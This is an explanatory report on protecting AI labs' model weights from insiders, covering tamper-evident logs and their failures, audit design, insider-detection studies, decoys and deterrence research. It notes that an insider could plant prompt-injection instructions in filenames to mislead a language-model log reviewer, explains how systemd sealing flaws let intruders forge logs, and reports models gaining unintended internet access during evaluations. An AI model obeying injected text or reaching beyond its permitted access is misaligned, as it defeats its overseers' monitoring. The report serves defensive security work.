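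In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures of public logs between 2016 and 2025. In six of them, the operator never added certificates it had promised to include. Ayer recommends that operators issue a receipt only after signing and storing a new root. A lab that follows this advice still has to trust that the log server stored the entry.

### Stolen signing keys

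In May 2020 an intruder broke into a certificate log run by DigiCert through a flaw in Salt, the software that managed its servers. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, wrote that the intruder seemed not to have noticed the signing key. But DigiCert could not prove the key was safe, so it assumed it had been stolen. It set the last root signed before the break-in as the cut-off and advised others to distrust anything logged later. DigiCert's other logs were unaffected because they ran on separate systems.

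Chrome stopped treating the log as current. It could do so without breaking websites because it already required each certificate to appear in more than one log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome cannot tell accidental from deliberate misbehaviour and treats nearly all log failures as deliberate.

A lab that keeps its signing key in a hardware security module has to trust the module's manufacturer and everyone who can use it to sign. Keys held in ordinary memory may leak through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes. Zhao and colleagues say their Nitro system only partly protects against such leaks.

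### Split views and witnesses

In a split view, the log's operator shows different histories to different readers. A lab's log server could show its security team a tree that records a theft and show its outside auditor one that omits it. Each tree would pass its own consistency proofs, so neither reader would notice unless they compared roots. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, found that this comparison, called gossip, was not widespread.

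Witnesses compare a log's roots on the readers' behalf. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, witnesses do not check the content of entries, so they will sign the root of a log full of false ones.

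The number of signatures readers require determines how many dishonest witnesses an operator needs to get two conflicting histories accepted. An honest witness signs only one of the two, so if there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures, the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
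|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 5 |

If a log needs signatures from only two of five witnesses, the operator can get two conflicting histories signed by sending each to a different pair of honest witnesses. Requiring three of five is also weak, because the operator then needs only one dishonest witness to sign both histories.

Sigsum, an open-source system for publicly logging signatures, is a working example. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, describes the system's first standard set of rules for real use, which names two logs and three witnesses. Three companies run the witnesses, but all three have the same parent company, a weakness Rudberg acknowledges. The ArmoredWitness network has a similar problem. Custodians around the world hold its 15 small hardware devices, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, operates the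 network. In *Certificate Transparency*, IPng Networks, a separate operator, offers its own witnesses, including one for testing that it promises to support until December 2029.

A lab could also publish its root outside the company, in a public log or a newspaper. This helps only if someone keeps the published value and compares it with the lab's own. Signed roots usually include the number of entries, so a lab that published one every minute would reveal when its staff were using the weights. Publishing once a day would reveal much less.

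### How often public logs fail

Of the 23 failures that Ayer counted, 16 were fatal to the log. Four involved conflicting roots:

- In 2016 the Spanish operator Izenpe used its live signing key for a test log as well, which inadvertently created a split view, according to Certificate Transparency's published history.
- In 2017 a log run by Venafi produced conflicting roots after a cloud storage outage, as *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017) recounts.
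- In 2020 an operator connected a test log to live data, which damaged two logs.

Ayer lists no failures caused by an operator's deliberate deception. Most resulted from design mistakes, and Ayer estimates that better design would have prevented between 12 and 18 of them. Cosmic rays probably caused two. A post on Ayer's website, agwa.name, discusses a log that became unusable in 2021 because a single bit had flipped. Faults have continued in 2026. In April, Stradling (2026) reported in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* that an index his company had rebuilt was showing signs of corruption again.

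The 23 cases don't give a failure rate, because the count excludes logs that ran without trouble. They suggest that a lab's first failed proof will probably be an accident. Staff may learn to dismiss such alarms as accidents, so the lab should decide in advance who investigates and who can close the investigation.

### The flaws in the systemd journal

Almost all modern versions of Linux install the systemd journal as their logging software by default. Since 2012 it has offered sealing, which administrators have to switch on. Sealing is a form of forward security that changes the key at fixed intervals instead of after each entry. The underlying theory was sound, but Dörre and Ottenhues found three flaws in the implementation, all present from the start.

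The worst flaw let an intruder change old log entries without detection. If each sealing key covers 15 minutes, someone who breaks in at 8:35 can get the key for 8:30 to 8:45 but not the earlier ones. The verification tool rejected entries that were too new for their key, but it didn't check for entries that were too old. The intruder could therefore change a message from 8:04, remove the old seals and reseal everything with the current key, and the tool would report no problem.

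Another flaw let an intruder truncate the log. The journal wrote no seal for a period without messages, so an intruder could delete the most recent sealed periods and make it look as if no messages had been logged during them. The last flaw was that the seal did not cover the index, which the journal uses to filter messages, for example by program. An intruder could therefore hide an entry from a filtered view while leaving it in the file.

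Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws in January 2023, but the developers stopped replying in March. In July, a maintainer proposed phasing out the feature and later removing its code (quoted in Obenour, 2023, *deprecating Forward-Secure Sealing (FSS) in the journal*). Instead, the project accepted fixes for the first two flaws and released them in December. The truncation fix is incomplete. If the logging service stopped during the last full period before a break-in, an intruder can still delete what the service recorded after it restarted. SUSE, a Linux supplier, lists the truncation flaw as "Won't fix" for some older products. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, marks the index flaw as disputed in *CVE-2023-31437 Detail* and notes that the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability.

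Dörre and Ottenhues proved their corrected design secure, but a proof can be wrong. Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, broke three published designs that had security proofs and identified the errors in those proofs. A lab should therefore test its log by attacking it. Someone could delete an entry, remove the last hour of entries and reseal an old record with a new key, then check whether the verification tool detects the changes.

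Even a correct implementation depends on keeping the verification key secret, because anyone who copies it can compute every sealing key and forge the whole log. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing*, a manual for a system that uses the feature, tells operators to back up verification keys to secure offline storage immediately after the first start.

### Separating the people who use weights from the people who run the log

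Many of these attacks are easy for a person who controls both the weights and the log. Separation of duties means dividing the work so that no one person controls both.

| Role | Work | Forbidden | Where the lab records their actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight engineers | Run and change models | Administering the log | Main log |
| Log administrators | Maintain the log server | Reaching weights or decryption keys | Separate log run by another team |
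| Account administrators | Create accounts and assign permissions | Giving themselves either of the roles above | Both logs, with an alert for each change |
| Auditors | Check roots, proofs and entries | Changing the log or opening weights | Main log, including their searches |

Account administrators are easy to overlook. Someone who can add an account to any group can join both teams, and the owner of the lab's main cloud account may be able to do the same. An administrator who can restore the log server from last week's backup can also erase a week of entries.

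Whoever runs the separate log needs checking too. With Schneier and Kelsey's method, the two logs exchange their latest links, so the lab doesn't need an endless series of logs to check each other. But if both logs' administrators report to the same manager, that manager may be able to order them to hide a change. Small labs will struggle to find enough people, and may do better to pay an outside firm to run the separate log.

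### Who can check senior executives?

An executive may be able to misuse weights without tampering with the log. A chief executive can tell an administrator to grant access, tell the security team to drop an inquiry, or fire anyone who objects. The log may record the grant accurately, but that helps little if everyone who reads it works for the chief executive.

A board of directors can use an internal audit team that reports to it directly, though a board is a poor check on a founder who dominates it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, say such a team could examine access controls, logging and weight protection. They expect findings about these controls to stay valid longer than findings about models, because the controls change more slowly. They also note that it is difficult to keep auditors independent in fast-moving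 companies led by their founders.

An outside auditor is harder to dismiss quietly, but usually depends on what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The company also usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose exploring other ways to pay auditors, along with a body that supervises them and can withdraw their accreditation.

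A regulator with legal powers can demand records that an executive would prefer to withhold, and the executive cannot fire the regulator. But the regulator may lack the expertise to interpret those records, and keeping copies of sensitive logs in its offices would give thieves another target.

The board's own auditors are probably the best choice for routine checks because they can see the most, but they should not hold the only copy of the evidence. The lab can automatically send every root to an outside auditor, and alert both that auditor and the board to any access by executives and any changes to the logging system. An executive would then have to silence people in two organisations, and a regulator could later compare their copies.

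### Auditing the log without reading staff data

An outside auditor can check that a log is intact without seeing any names. Each Sigsum entry, for instance, contains only a checksum, a fingerprint of the signer's public key and a signature, 128 bytes in all. Sigsum's designers list emergency access and remote control of servers among the possible uses.

Hashing alone doesn't keep an access record private, however, because an auditor can guess the contents and hash each guess. A lab with 3,000 employees and 500 checkpoints has about 130 billion combinations of person, checkpoint and second in a day. A graphics card that computes ten billion hashes a second could try them all in 13 seconds. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to each field before hashing it. An audit could then work like this:

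1. The lab replaces names with staff codes when it writes each entry, and hashes every field separately with its own random number. The hash of the whole entry covers these field hashes.
2. The auditor receives every root and checks the consistency proofs.
3. The auditor compares the number of entries with independent totals, such as the key service's count of released keys.
4. The auditor chooses some entries. For each one, the lab reveals the time, the approval and the codes of the requester and approver, along with their random numbers and an inclusion proof. It keeps the other fields hidden.
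5. The auditor recomputes the hashes and checks that the approval came first and that the two codes differ.

The auditor learns whether the lab followed its two-person rule, but not who was involved. One person could hold two codes, so somebody with access to personnel records has to check the list that connects codes to names. In a small team, the time of an access may be enough to identify someone. Gomez and colleagues suggest clean rooms and time-limited access for auditors who need to see more.

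An auditor who checks a random sample of entries is likely to catch a widespread fault but miss a rare one. If 1 percent of 10,000 entries lack a proper approval, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one entry lacks it, the chance is 3 percent. The auditor should therefore check every entry in which a person opened the weights directly, which is practical if few people have access.

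## How well does monitoring find a malicious insider?

A lab has few records of people opening the weights directly, so a person can read all of those. The rest of its records are far too large to read in full, so software has to choose which entries a person will read. In the most realistic public tests, this software moved many malicious acts towards the top of a very long list, but it also ranked thousands of innocent acts above some of them. Thieves are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false unless the lab watches a small group or checks each alarm against other evidence.

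### Ways to raise an alarm

A fixed rule raises an alarm whenever someone does a particular thing, such as reading more than 500 gigabytes of weights in a day. Rules run quickly, and staff can easily explain an alarm to the person who set it off. But rules detect only behavior that someone anticipated, and an insider who learns the limit can avoid an alarm by staying just below it.

Other software looks for unusual behaviour. It can compare a person's activity with their own past activity, which picks up changes, such as an engineer who has never used a portable drive suddenly filling one. This misses someone who has been stealing since their first week, because the theft is part of their normal record. Comparing people with colleagues in the same job may catch that thief, but it also keeps flagging anyone whose work is unusual, such as a lab's only specialist in compressing models.

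Software can also check each access for a work reason, such as an approved job, and flag for review only those without one. The lab can also plant a honeytoken, a decoy file or credential with no legitimate use, so that any access to it is suspicious.

Like an investigator, a language model can review records of an engineer's requests, messages and file reads for a day, describe what the engineer seems to have been doing, and judge whether it fits the job. It can use written explanations, which ordinary statistics handle badly, but text can also mislead it. Zhang and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which untrusted content contains instructions that override the ones the model is supposed to follow. An insider could put such instructions in a filename or in the stated reason for a request.

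### Six hundred false alarms for one thief

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, one person steals something each year, and the monitoring software flags 1 percent of innocent staff each month. The number of false alarms a year is then:

```
5,000 × 0.01 × 12 = 600
```

Even if the software catches every thief, only one alarm in 601 is real. If each alarm takes three hours to investigate, the lab spends 1,800 hours a year, roughly one full-time job, to find one person. In the process, it investigates about 50 innocent employees every month.

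Raising the software's alert threshold reduces false alarms but will probably miss some thieves. If the software flags only 0.1 percent of innocent staff each month, false alarms fall to 60 a year. If it also catches half the thieves, the lab gets one true alarm every two years, along with about 120 false ones.

Watching fewer people can improve the odds much more, depending on how the lab chooses them. The table uses the same 1 percent rate and assumes the software catches every thief in the group.

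| Who the lab watches | False alarms a year | Thieves in the group a year | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 600 | 1 | 1 in 601 |
| The 200 people who can open the weights, if the thief must be one of them | 24 | 1 | 1 in 25 |
| The same, if only 40 people can open the weights | 5 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 40 people chosen at random | 5 | 0.008 | 1 in 601 |
| 750 people who leave during the year, each for their last month | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 in 16 |

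Watching 40 random people reduces the work but doesn't change the odds that an alarm points to a real thief, because the lab also stops watching nearly every possible thief. The odds improve only if people in the group are more likely to be thieves than people outside it. Choosing the people with access improves the odds for copying weights, but not for a secret that anyone could overhear in the canteen. Someone without access to the weights has to use the account of someone who has it, so the alarm will still be on a watched account.

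The last row assumes that half of all thieves copy the material in their final month. Carnegie Mellon's cases suggest that many do, but the figure of half is invented. A lab that monitored only departing employees would miss thieves who did their copying earlier.

Combining two kinds of evidence reduces false alarms. If checking for a work reason clears 95 percent of the innocent people the software flags, 600 false alarms fall to 30. This requires the checks to be reasonably independent. An engineer on a deadline works late and reads more files than usual, so separate rules for odd hours and large reads will often flag the same innocent person.

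### Why artificial data flatters detectors

Employers rarely share real activity logs, so Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division publishes artificial ones. Software generates logins, emails, web visits and file copies for the employees of a fictional company, including malicious employees who follow scripts. One widely used version covers 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, over about 17 months. A later version has 4,000 employees and five malicious insiders.

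Papers often report accuracy above 99 percent on this data, but accuracy is a poor measure for detecting anything rare. If each of the 1,000 employees works 350 days, the log covers 350,000 employee-days. If each of the 70 insiders misbehaves on ten days, 700 of those employee-days are malicious. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.8 percent accurate.

Insiders are also easier to catch in the artificial company than in a real one. Seven percent of its employees are malicious, compared with one in 5,000 in the example above. Its innocent employees have fairly regular habits, while real ones change projects, cover for sick colleagues and work through the night before a launch. The 70 insiders follow just three scripts, so a program that learns from some of them and then finds the others may only have learned to recognise a script. CERT also publishes which employees are the insiders,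 so researchers can keep adjusting a program until it scores well.

A high score on this data is therefore weak evidence that a program would work at a lab, but a low score is stronger evidence that it wouldn't, because a program that misses scripted thefts in orderly simulated activity is unlikely to do better with real employees.

### The DARPA test

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a much harder test, funded by the US military research agency DARPA. The researchers used the activity of about 5,500 real people at an organisation they could not name. Software on each computer recorded around 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, file access, emails, messages, printing and web use. A red team led by CERT, playing the attackers, wrote scenarios based on known cases and added the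 thieves' actions to the records of real employees. The researchers received the answers only after producing their results.

In October 2012 the red team planted two groups of three people, each stealing intellectual property to start a rival company. Their malicious activity covered 44 user-days (a user-day is everything one person did on one day). *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, a 2017 follow-up by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, put that month's total at about 150,000 user-days.

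Two of the detectors show how much the results depend on the choice of score. The unusual-day detector compared each day with the same person's other days. It then created an equal number of fake days by drawing each measurement separately, which breaks the usual correlations between measurements. A fake day might combine heavy printing with almost no file activity. The detector learned to tell real days from fake ones and gave high scores to real days that looked fake.

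The conspiracy detector looked only for a leader recruiting colleagues to steal. It combined each person's file activity with that of everyone they messaged, searched for people whose group handled an unusual mix of files, and counted suspicious phrases in their messages. Senator and colleagues built it from documented cases without knowing what the red team had planted.

| October 2012 | Unusual-day detector | Conspiracy detector |
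|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.979 | 0.789 |
| Malicious user-days in the top 50 | 2 of 44 | 6 of 44 |
| In the top 500 | 5 | 12 |
| In the top 5,000 | 37 | 15 |

AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious day ranks above a randomly chosen innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Even at 0.979, the average malicious day has 2.1 percent of the innocent days ranked above it, or about 3,150 of 150,000. A team that could review 50 user-days a month would have found three times as many malicious ones with the conspiracy detector, despite its much lower AUC.

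Finding two of 44 is still useful, because an investigator may need only one lead to expose a group. Goldberg and colleagues calculated that someone reading down the best detector's list would have reached one conspiracy at the 13th user-day and the other at the 17th. That person would still have had to recognise each conspiracy, and the planted actions were only about half a percent of what each thief did that month.

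A small review team would have done better comparing people with each other than with their own past, at least in September, which had 98 malicious user-days. When the unusual-day detector used each person's own past, it put three malicious days in its top 500 and 72 in its top 5,000. When it compared each person with everyone else on the same day, it put 20 in the top 500 and 57 in the top 5,000.

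These results are probably still too favourable. The red team planted six thieves in October and 13 in September. At a lab with one thief a year, every name on the list would be innocent in most months. The researchers also ran 484 experiments, so some detectors were bound to look good by luck. The results also depended heavily on how the planted thieves behaved. They copied files to removable drives, which helped detectors that counted such copies. They made little use of the web, so a detector that looked only at web use scored 0.477 in September, slightly worse than guessing.

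Goldberg and colleagues extended the test to 16 months and 54 planted cases, based on 28 scenarios. Individual detectors were unreliable, and one that ranked first in May 2013 did much worse in other months. Averaging the scores of several dissimilar detectors gave a monthly AUC between 0.75 and 0.93, usually close to that of the best single detector, which nobody could have identified in advance. An AUC of 0.75 means that, on average, a quarter of innocent days score as more suspicious than a malicious day.

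Detectors built for a known crime were also unreliable. In June 2013 the red team planted three thieves who took screenshots of sensitive data. The detector for stolen intellectual property scored 0.98 on one of them and 0.47 on each of the others, while the combined score was at least 0.81 for all three. It makes sense for a lab to run specific detectors for the thefts it most fears and a broad combination for thefts it has not anticipated.

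Neither paper could measure the true rate of false alarms. Senator and colleagues treated all real activity as innocent, which is reasonable when thieves are rare. But if one of the 5,500 employees was stealing, a detector that ranked that person first got a worse score for it.

The prototype also took up to 20 days to load a month's data and run the detectors on a 40-processor server, although a later version ran weekly. Faster computers have reduced that delay, and software written since 2014 may rank people better. But someone can copy a checkpoint in minutes, so a weekly list is suited only to thefts that continue for months.

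### Looking for a work reason

Unlike a lab with a few unusual reads, a hospital has thousands of staff who legitimately open patients' records every day. Patients can learn from a log who opened their records, but not why. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) points out that the reason for most accesses is recorded elsewhere in the hospital's database.

Fabbri and LeFevre's method uses explanation templates, which are general patterns that connect the person who opened a record to the patient. One template might be "the patient had an appointment with this doctor". If the software finds such an appointment, it can show the patient why the doctor opened the record. The accesses that fit no template are the ones to investigate. Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on an access log and records from the University of Michigan Health System, where general templates explained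 many accesses.

An AI lab could use the same idea with its own records:

- The engineer's name is on an approved job that needed this checkpoint.
- The engineer was on call when a server that runs this model failed.
- The reviewer's manager assigned them the evaluation that this transcript belongs to.

Templates work best when access is also limited. If they explain 95 percent of 6,000 human reads a month, 300 remain unexplained, which is too many to question properly. If access limits reduced the total to 60 reads, only about three would remain.

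Someone with a valid work reason to access files can still steal them. Edward Snowden's job gave him a reason to move files in bulk, and an engineer who plans to steal a checkpoint can first request a job that needs it. Templates are better at catching people who browse outside their work, as Twitter's Ali Alzabarah allegedly did, than people who misuse the access their work requires. They also flag legitimate access when the supporting records are poor. A doctor who helps with an emergency in another ward may have no appointment on record to explain the access, and an engineer who fixes a fault at a colleague's spoken request will look suspicious until someone asks the colleague.

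### The decoy at Rippling

Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, sued its competitor Deel in March 2025, alleging that Deel had paid a Rippling employee to spy. The employee, Keith O'Brien, managed payroll compliance in Dublin. According to Rippling's press release *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025), O'Brien searched the company's Slack more than 6,000 times in four months and searched for the word "Deel" an average of 23 times a day.

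A payroll manager has little reason to study sales prospects, so a comparison with other payroll managers might have flagged O'Brien within days. Rippling credits its security team with detecting the activity. But *Lawsuit Over Corporate Espionage Sounds Like a Raw 'Deel'*, Yona's summary of the complaint, describes a reporter contacting Rippling in February 2025 after finding its Slack messages in Deel's data. Rippling then found the search terms those messages had in common and looked for an employee who had used them. So Rippling used its logs to identify the suspect after an outsider had revealed the leak.

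Rippling used a decoy to find out who was behind the searches. It created a Slack channel called "d-defectors" that nobody had used, then mentioned it in a letter to Deel's chairman, Deel's head of US legal affairs and an outside lawyer. The letter implied that the channel contained material of interest to Deel. Within hours, someone using O'Brien's account searched for the channel for the first time.

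The decoy worked well because an innocent explanation for O'Brien's search was unlikely. His earlier searches might have come from curiosity or a misunderstanding of his job, but he had no ordinary way to learn the name of an unused channel that afternoon. The search linked his account to somebody who knew what was in the letter. It did not show which of the three recipients had passed the name on, or whether one of them had told someone else first.

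Fortune (2025) reported that O'Brien admitted in an affidavit to an Irish court that Deel had paid him for confidential information. Calcalist's *Deel ‘spy’ avoids punishment as Irish court targets company’s CEO* reports that he had smashed his phone with an axe, but that the judge declined to punish him for contempt, citing his later cooperation. Rippling's *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice* quotes the US judge's order, which refers to an alleged promise of €5,000 a month, something an access log would not have recorded.

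Deel denies the allegations and says that O'Brien was a whistleblower whom Rippling pressured into telling a false story. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Charles Breyer let Rippling's racketeering and trade-secret claims go ahead (Bloomberg Government, *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel*, 2026). That ruling means only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claims. On 25 September he refused to bar O'Brien's testimony and sent Deel's main counterclaims to private arbitration (Stan, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*, 2026). The case continues, and no jury has heard it.

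A lab could plant decoys, such as a checkpoint named after a rumoured model, a false password in an engineering document or a folder labelled with the results of an unreleased evaluation. If one employee in 5,000 opened a decoy by accident each month, the lab would have 12 false alarms a year instead of 600. In practice, it would also have to handle false alarms from programs that open files indiscriminately, such as backup software, and from internal AI assistants that search widely to answer an innocent question.

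Decoys are good at catching people who explore unfamiliar files, but much less useful against an engineer who already works with the real checkpoint. Ding, for example, could take documents he had access to through his job, so he had no need to open unfamiliar ones. The people who create the decoys can also avoid them, so the lab should keep that group small and separate from the engineers who handle weights.

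### How warnings go missing

Reviewers who see one false alarm after another tend to give each less attention, a problem known as alert fatigue, and may dismiss a real alarm as a result. With 600 false alarms for each real one, a reviewer who marks every alarm as harmless without reading it will be right 99.8 percent of the time but miss every real one. A manager who judges reviewers by how many cases they close might rate this reviewer the highest on the team.

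The lab can test its reviewers much as it tests approvers, by planting realistic cases among the alarms and counting how many they catch. It can also combine repeated alarms about one event into a single case, and send reviewers only as many cases as they can investigate. This limit will miss some thieves, because cases below the cut-off go unread, but an overworked team will miss some anyway and won't know which. Human warnings can fail in the same way. Jack Teixeira's colleagues noticed his behaviour several times, but his unit passed on little of what they saw.

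Exemptions are harder to notice than alert fatigue because exempted activity sets off no alarms. Security staff may exempt jobs that set off many alarms in ordinary work. Administrators are an obvious example, and they often have the broadest access.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a setting meant for internal use had exempted a far larger group from its classifiers, programs that recognise and block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people help train models by conversing with them or rating their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges in that period.

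Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone seeking a weapon could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors. The setting also turned off logging of the conversations that the classifiers should have flagged. If it had turned off only the blocking, a sudden increase in logged dangerous requests might have exposed the mistake. Instead, reviewers received no flagged conversations, just as they would have if every contractor had behaved properly.

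Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, and its investigation is a rare public example of a language model reviewing activity records on this scale. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed during the period and flag harmful biological content. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
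| Deliberate tests of the model's safeguards | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62, along with a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk.

The review shows that a language model can narrow an enormous record to few enough conversations for people to read. It provides much less evidence about how many dangerous conversations the model missed, because reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. To estimate how many it missed, a lab would have to plant harmful conversations in the record and count how many the model flagged.

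Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms in its first risk report, published in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps existed. In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but that access had been possible for several weeks.

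Systems outside the main product are especially easy to overlook. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour by its models. He points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone had collected network logs from those evaluations and who was responsible for reading them.

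In one case planted in the DARPA test, the red team simulated an employee who evaded the recording software. The evasion was itself conspicuous, and the combined detectors scored 0.98. A lab can catch evasion this way only if it expects a record and can notice when one is missing, and Anthropic did not expect records for its contractors. A lab can check its coverage by listing every kind of account and every system that can reach a model, then using each one to send a harmless test request that should set off an alarm. A single test from a contractor's account in May 2025 could have revealed that the filters were off.

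## Does being monitored deter insiders?

Monitoring can prevent thefts that no software would have caught, because some people decide not to steal if they expect to be caught. Researchers can't count those decisions directly, so they compare employees or workplaces with and without monitoring. They have mostly studied small offences, such as reading a stranger's medical record or pocketing a customer's payment for a drink.

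### Certainty, speed and severity

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, assumes that people weigh what they would gain from an offence against how likely, swift and severe they expect the punishment to be. Deterrence therefore depends on what employees believe about monitoring, even if they are mistaken. They may behave well because they wrongly think that someone reviews every file read, or steal despite perfect logging because they think that nobody does. A log kept secret from employees can't deter them, although it can still be used to catch them.

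Certainty matters most because the other two parts depend on it. Someone who sees no chance of being caught won't care about the penalty. Suppose getting caught would cost an employee $1 million in lost pay and legal trouble. If the employee puts the chance at one in 1,000, the expected cost of stealing is $1,000. Raising the chance to one in ten makes it $100,000. Raising only the severity would have the same effect if the penalty were $100 million, which no employer can impose. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

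Surveys of information security give weak support to the same conclusion. Across 35 studies published between 2003 and 2018, with about 10,500 respondents, compliance with security rules correlated at 0.33 with the certainty of formal punishment and 0.29 with its severity (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those two figures are too close to show that certainty matters more. The correlation with the speed of punishment was lowest, at 0.22, but only four studies measured it.

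Most of these studies relied on what people said about their own behaviour or intentions. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, for example, surveyed 303 staff at a Taiwanese medical centre, and those who expected certain or severe sanctions were more likely to say they would comply. Only one of the 35 studies dealt with plainly malicious acts. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers should examine the theory's basic assumptions directly, because they may not hold in every security setting.

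### Warnings at a hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial that measured behaviour instead of intentions. The trial covered 444 staff whom monitoring software at a large academic medical centre had caught opening the record of a patient they were not treating. The centre emailed a random 219 of them on the night of the access. The email said the centre had identified them as opening a record without a known work reason, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email, and the centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended.

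Over the seven-month trial, four of the warned staff (2 percent) improperly opened a record again, compared with 90 of the others (40 percent). The same software monitored both groups, but only the warned staff had learned that somebody had noticed their improper access. The trial is therefore unusually direct evidence that a log deters far better when people see it working.

The study can't show which part of the warning mattered. The email arrived within hours, so the certainty and speed of detection changed together, and some staff may have stopped simply because they learned the rule. Of the unwarned group's 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation, so the warnings mainly stopped people from reopening a record. That is useful in a hospital, but someone stealing a model's weights needs to open them only once.

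Culbertson had a commercial interest in the result. Protenus (2022) names him as its chief executive, and the company sells software that monitors access to patient records. The trial's registration, Protenus' *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, lists the company as the lead sponsor and describes the trial as randomised, but the published paper describes it as nonrandomised. The paper's statistical methods also include a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different study. Such slips can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 2 and 40 percent, but an independent team should repeat the trial.

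### Theft in restaurants

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) used about two years of sales records to study theft by waiting staff at 392 American restaurants in five chains. All the restaurants installed software that reported suspected theft. In the most common trick, a waiter takes cash for a drink, moves the drink to another customer's bill in the computer and keeps the money.

The chains installed the software at different times, set by the supplier's schedule and not by how much theft each restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare changes at restaurants that had just installed it with changes over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting for it. The supplier also ran the software on older records and found thefts that managers had never seen.

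Theft that the software could identify fell by 22 percent, or about $24 a week at each restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, so it wasn't just a brief reaction to the new software, though fewer restaurants had data for the third month. Revenue rose by much more, about $2,975 a week. Waiters may have worked harder for tips to replace the income they had lost from theft, or the software may have deterred a lot of theft that it could not detect.

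Few managers seem to have fired anyone. Replacing staff was expensive and direct accusations could cause resentment, so most managers announced the software or let word of it get out. The journal version of *Cleaning House* attributes the results mainly to existing workers changing their behaviour, and less to staff turnover. As in the hospital, people responded when they learned they could be monitored, before any punishment.

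The effect was still modest. Nearly four-fifths of identifiable theft continued, even though the software reported only cases too obvious for a waiter to plausibly deny. Workers with a record of theft were also more likely to leave, apparently by choice, after restaurants installed the software. Such departures help a restaurant, but they might leave an AI lab worse off for a while, because many insiders who steal intellectual property take it in their last month on the job.

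### When monitoring makes people behave worse

Other experiments found that monitoring had no deterrent effect or increased misconduct. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to steal office equipment, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. This could be because employers install monitoring where staff already misbehave, so Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half to expect electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The half that expected surveillance cheated more.

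Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. People may feel less responsible for avoiding wrongdoing when someone else has the job of catching it. But Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific offence, such as theft by restaurant workers, when detection brings a quick response.

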